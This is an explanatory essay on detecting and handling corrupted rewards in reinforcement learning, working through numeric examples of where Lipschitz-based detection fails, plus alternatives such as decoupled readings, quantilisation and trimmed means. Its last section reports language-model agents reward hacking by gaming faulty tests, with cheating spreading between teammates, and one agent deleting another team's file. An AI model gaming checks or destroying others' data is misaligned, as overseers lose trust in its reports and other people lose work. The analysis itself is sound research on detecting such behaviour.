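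One possible explanation is that the 6 is a misprint and the reported return includes the corrected rewards. At (1, 2), for example, the neighbour at (1, 1) has a reward of 9, which makes the lower bound 8, and the neighbour at (1, 3) has a reward of 7, which makes the upper bound 8. The corrected reward would then equal the true reward, and a route through this cell would have a corrected return of 64. The agent would have succeeded without meeting the condition of Proposition 3, but only in an easy case, where the bounds determine the true reward exactly. That would be little evidence of how it performs in environments where the bounds are loose.

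Alternatively, the corrupt cells in the actual experiment may have been somewhere else, and the agent may have found an optimal route around them. Both returns would then be 64 for the same reason as in Corners, and the experiment would not have relaxed the condition. Finally, if the true reward was 6, at least one of the corrupt cells was next to a cell with a reward of 9. That breaks the Lipschitz condition itself and makes the lower bound higher than the true reward. Even then, the reported true return would be impossible.

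So OnTheWay is weak evidence that the method works when every optimal route passes through corrupt states. This doesn't affect the Corners result.

### The cost of detection, and noise

The detecting agent learned more slowly than PPO with the true reward, needing 1.81 and 2.08 times as many episodes in the two grids. Part of the slowdown may come from corrections that change between trajectories. An agent that walks straight up column 4 in Corners sees only rewards of 6 before the corrupt corner, so the lower bound from that trajectory is 5. If it arrives through (0, 3), which has a reward of 7, the bound is 6. PPO would receive different rewards for the same cell and need more episodes to settle on a policy.

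Needing twice as many episodes is a small drawback when the true return rises from the worst possible to the best. But both grids have only 25 cells, and the ratio could be quite different in a larger environment. Detection also takes computing time, because the algorithm compares every pair of states on a trajectory. A trajectory with five different states has 10 pairs, and one with 1,000 has about 500,000.

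Mancuso and colleagues also warn that even small random errors can make the detection algorithm list good states as corrupt, because it stops only when the next state has a violation of exactly zero. In Corners, the goal has a reward of 10 and the cell next to it has 9, the largest difference that the Lipschitz condition allows. If the agent observed 10.3 and 8.8, the two cells would conflict even though neither sensor had seriously failed.

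The designer could allow for this by adding a margin to the distances. If each observed reward can be wrong by up to 0.5, a margin of 1 between any two different states prevents false conflicts between good ones. But it also hides smaller corruption. A corrupt corner that showed 9 instead of 11 would normally conflict with three good cells. With the margin, it would conflict with only one, so the algorithm could no longer identify which of the two was corrupt.

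## When the method fails, and other ways to handle corrupted reward

The detection algorithm relies on false rewards standing out from their surroundings and true rewards blending in. Either can fail in quite ordinary environments.

### Slopes and plateaus

Suppose a corridor has eleven states, one metre apart, with a true reward of 0 everywhere. The robot's sensor drifts as it moves away from the charging station, so the observed reward rises from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. Any two states differ in observed reward by exactly the distance between them, so no pair breaks the Lipschitz condition. The algorithm finds a violation of zero at the first state it checks and returns an empty list. The agent then learns to go to the far end of the corridor and stay there, as it would without detection. An error of any size can go undetected if it builds up gradually enough from state to state.

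A steep edge doesn't always help either. Take ten states in a line, one unit apart, again with a true reward of 0 everywhere, and let the last five all show 5. Counting violations gives:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
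| Reward after correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

States 5 and 6, on either side of the border, each conflict with four states. State 10's reward is just as wrong as state 6's, but state 10 has no violations because every state that shows 0 is at least 5 units away. The algorithm lists states 5 and 6, then 4 and 7, and then stops, because states 3 and 8 differ by 5 at a distance of 5. It throws out two good states and keeps three corrupt ones. The lower Lipschitz bounds for the four listed states then come from state 8, whose reward of 5 is false, so the correction produces a smooth slope that leads the agent into the false region.

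No rule for comparing rewards and distances would fix this, because the agent would observe the same numbers if the true reward were 5 everywhere and the rewards observed in the first five states were wrong. A constant true reward is also as smooth as a reward can be. This is a ten-state example of the mirror world in the No Free Lunch theorem.

The method can fail even when the corrupt region covers less than half the line. If only the last three states show 5, state 7, which is good, still has three violations, while state 10, which is corrupt, has two. If only the last two show 5, counting violations works, since the corrupt states have four and three and no good state has more than two. But adding up the sizes of the violations fails, because state 8, which is good, has a total of 7 and state 10 has only 6. In an earlier example, the total worked and the count didn't, so neither measure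 is always better. Errors that come in groups were also harder for the image classifiers that Drory and colleagues trained on wrong labels.

### A goal that looks like a fault

The method can also go wrong when nothing is corrupt. Suppose a 5 by 5 grid has a true reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The goal conflicts with all 24 other cells, which don't conflict with each other. The algorithm therefore lists the goal as the only corrupt state. It replaces the goal's reward with the lower bound, which is 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent gets less reward at the goal than in any other cell.

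Many tasks have rewards like this, such as a game that the agent either wins or loses. If the designer made each step count as 10 units of distance, the goal would pass the test, but so would a false 10 in any other cell, because rewards between 0 and 10 would never conflict.

A more careful designer might keep the ordinary distances and place only the goal 10 units from every other cell. A false reward of 10 in another corner would conflict with the 23 remaining cells, and the algorithm would detect it. This works only because the designer has given the algorithm the goal's location.

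The same difficulty applies to any choice of distance, because the right scale depends on the true reward. The ideal distance would be the difference in true reward, but a designer who could calculate that would have little need for the reward signal.

### Could the agent learn the distance?

Mancuso and colleagues suggest that the distance between states could be learned. They point to existing methods for doing this, and they make learning the distance from the agent's trajectories or a supervisor's answers a priority for future work. Earlier research on safe exploration, which also assumed smooth rewards, used distances tied to the environment's known transitions or straight-line distance. Mancuso and colleagues allow any distance, which makes their method more general but requires someone to choose which distance to use.

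Observed rewards are a poor source for the agent to learn the distance from. Bisimulation metrics, a well-known family of distances cited in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), put two states close together if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Up to a fixed scale, such a distance is never smaller than the difference in reward. If the agent computed it from corrupt rewards, it would put every corrupt state far from its neighbours, and nothing would break the Lipschitz condition.

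Transitions are safer, because a broken reward sensor doesn't change how many steps separate two states. But they contain no information about how much the true reward can change in one step, and the goal in the last example is only one step from its neighbours.

The remaining source is the supervisor, which seems the most promising because it brings in information about true reward. If a supervisor gives true rewards of 3 and 5 for two neighbouring states, a step has to count as at least 2. But the questions put to the supervisor may miss the place where true reward changes fastest, and the algorithm would then flag that place as corrupt.

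### Readings from elsewhere

If a supervisor is available, the agent may not need a distance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so if the sensor fails in the shower, readings from other rooms can't correct it. Everitt and colleagues studied what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can receive a reading in one state about the reward of another. The house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

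They assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it gets a reading, and that at most q states corrupt readings. For example, if there are two states with possible rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt, an ordinary agent might read 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1, with one faulty reading in the last two cases. A decoupled agent gets readings about both states in each state. If it reads 0 and 1 in both places, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

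The general theorem says that the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and if, for each state, one of these holds:

- the agent can get a reading about it from a state known to be safe, or
- the agent can get readings about it from more than 2q states.

A safe reading gives the agent the true reward immediately. Otherwise, at most q readings are wrong, so if there are more than 2q, the correct ones are in the majority, and they all agree. If the agent can learn the true reward and maximises its expected value, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. With ordinary rewards, the same kind of agent could do almost as badly as possible.

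If the agent in the line of ten states could get readings about every state from every other, a majority vote would handle up to four corrupt states, whether their false rewards formed a spike, a slope or a plateau. Five corrupt states could produce a tie, but a single safe state would break it.

The theorem shows what is possible more than it provides a practical guarantee. For a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, the proof's upper bound on the expected learning time is about two quadrillion steps, because it uses a very crude estimate of how long a random walk takes to reach each cell.

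The more serious limitation is that the method works only if the errors depend on the agent's location. If the supervisor misjudges showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, so taking the majority answer won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such mistakes requires different assumptions. They also consider agents that learn by watching a person act. Such an agent mostly learns about states within a few steps of its current one, so it may not get enough independent readings of each state.

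By comparison, the spiky method needs no outside source of readings and doesn't require the agent to be able to return to every state. Mancuso and colleagues count both as advantages.

### Choosing at random among good options

In quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues also analysed, the agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. The agent doesn't try to find the corrupt states, but a random pick from a long list will probably miss a corrupt state even if that state has the highest observed reward.

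The guarantee requires good states to be plentiful: for every δ, at most a share δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. Let n be the number of states and q the largest possible number of corrupt ones. The list then has at least (1 − δ)n states on it in the basic calculation, and at most q of them are corrupt. In the worst case those q are worth nothing and the others are worth δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

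δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which keeps the average regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². This bound is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt, but rises to 0.36 when one in 25 is.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of at most about 0.03 per step. The quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goals and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one, depending on the threshold. Their results varied a lot between runs, as expected when so much depends on a single random choice.

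Quantilisation does worst with a single goal, a case the spiky method also gets wrong. Quantilisation does well when good options are common and score only slightly less than the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues note that the boat's circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilising agent might give up 20% of its observed score and choose from many winning strategies.

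When the agent can't simply stay in a good state, it has to choose between whole policies. If many policies lead to the same corrupt state, picking one of them at random doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues give a version that picks among policies with different sources of reward, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

### When only a few readings are wrong

A third approach assumes that someone has tampered with a small share of the data. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) let an adversary change the rewards by any amount in up to a fraction ε of the learning steps. They proved that this can ruin ordinary Q-learning even if ε is tiny. For example, suppose one action always gives 1 and another always gives −1. The adversary changes one reward in a hundred, to −300 for the good action and 300 for the bad one. The averages become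 −2.01 and 2.01, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action.

Maity and Mitra's remedy is a trimmed mean. For each action in each state, the algorithm uses half of the past reward readings to set upper and lower limits. It then replaces any reading in the other half that falls outside those limits with the nearest limit, and averages that half. If ε is below 1/16, the error in the learned values shrinks over time to a remainder proportional to √ε. Maity and Mitra conjecture that no algorithm can avoid a remainder of this size.

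The trimmed mean would not help the robot in the shower. It works only when most of the readings for each action in each state are correct, and the shower sensor reads 1 on every visit. The spiky method can handle a state whose reading is always wrong but, unlike the trimmed mean, it can't handle small random errors.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering the shower example. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and an adversary may completely rewrite up to a fraction ε of them. The method can tolerate a state whose reward is always wrong if few of the trajectories pass through it. This depends on the data being fixed, because an agent that learns as it goes would return to the shower more and more often, until most of its data was corrupt.

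One approach describes each combination of state and action by a long list of features, possibly more than there are trajectories, and assumes that only a small number s of them matter. If the trajectories cover the behaviour of a good policy well enough, the limit on the agent's loss grows with √s, whereas earlier limits grew with the square root of the total number of features.

Tran and colleagues' model also contains a distance much like the one in the spiky method. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The rewards of two state-action pairs therefore can't differ by more than the largest difference between the pairs in any single feature, which is a Lipschitz condition. Tran and colleagues use the model to estimate the weights despite bad data, not to flag individual rewards. Someone still has to choose features for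 which the true reward is such a weighted sum.

### Language-model agents that cheat

Many current examples of corrupted reward come from language-model agents, programs that use a language model to do tasks such as writing code. In this setting, reward hacking means passing a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

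In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and let the agent give up and explain why. Passing the tests was the observed reward, and the faulty test corrupted it. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents weren't learning from reward in the usual sense. They could only see which programs the tests had accepted.

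Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these figures are more about how cheating spreads than how often it starts.

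Vaid's detection procedure has no equivalent of the distance between states. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models that didn't know which experimental condition it came from then checked it for specific signs, such as code that named a test's exact input. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid relying on such judgements, which can be wrong, by planting opportunities to cheat that a program can recognise automatically. This is a good way to measure how often agents cheat, but the designers know where the corruption is because they put it there.

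The obvious way to measure the distance between two programs is by how much their text differs, but this can't reliably separate corrupted reward from real improvement. Suppose a faulty test expects the wrong answer for some input. An honest program fails the test, but the same program passes with one extra line that returns the wrong answer for that input. Two nearly identical programs get different results, which looks like a spike. Fixing a real bug can also take a single line, though, and then the true reward jumps too, which is the same problem as with the lone goal.

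Comparing what the programs do might work better. The cheating line changes the output for only one input, whereas a bug fix will often change many outputs. But a designer who can run the programs on many other inputs and knows the right answers can simply test them there. Vaid similarly recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests work like the extra readings in decoupled reinforcement learning and have the same weakness. If whoever wrote the faulty test made the same mistake in the hidden ones, the cheat will pass those too.
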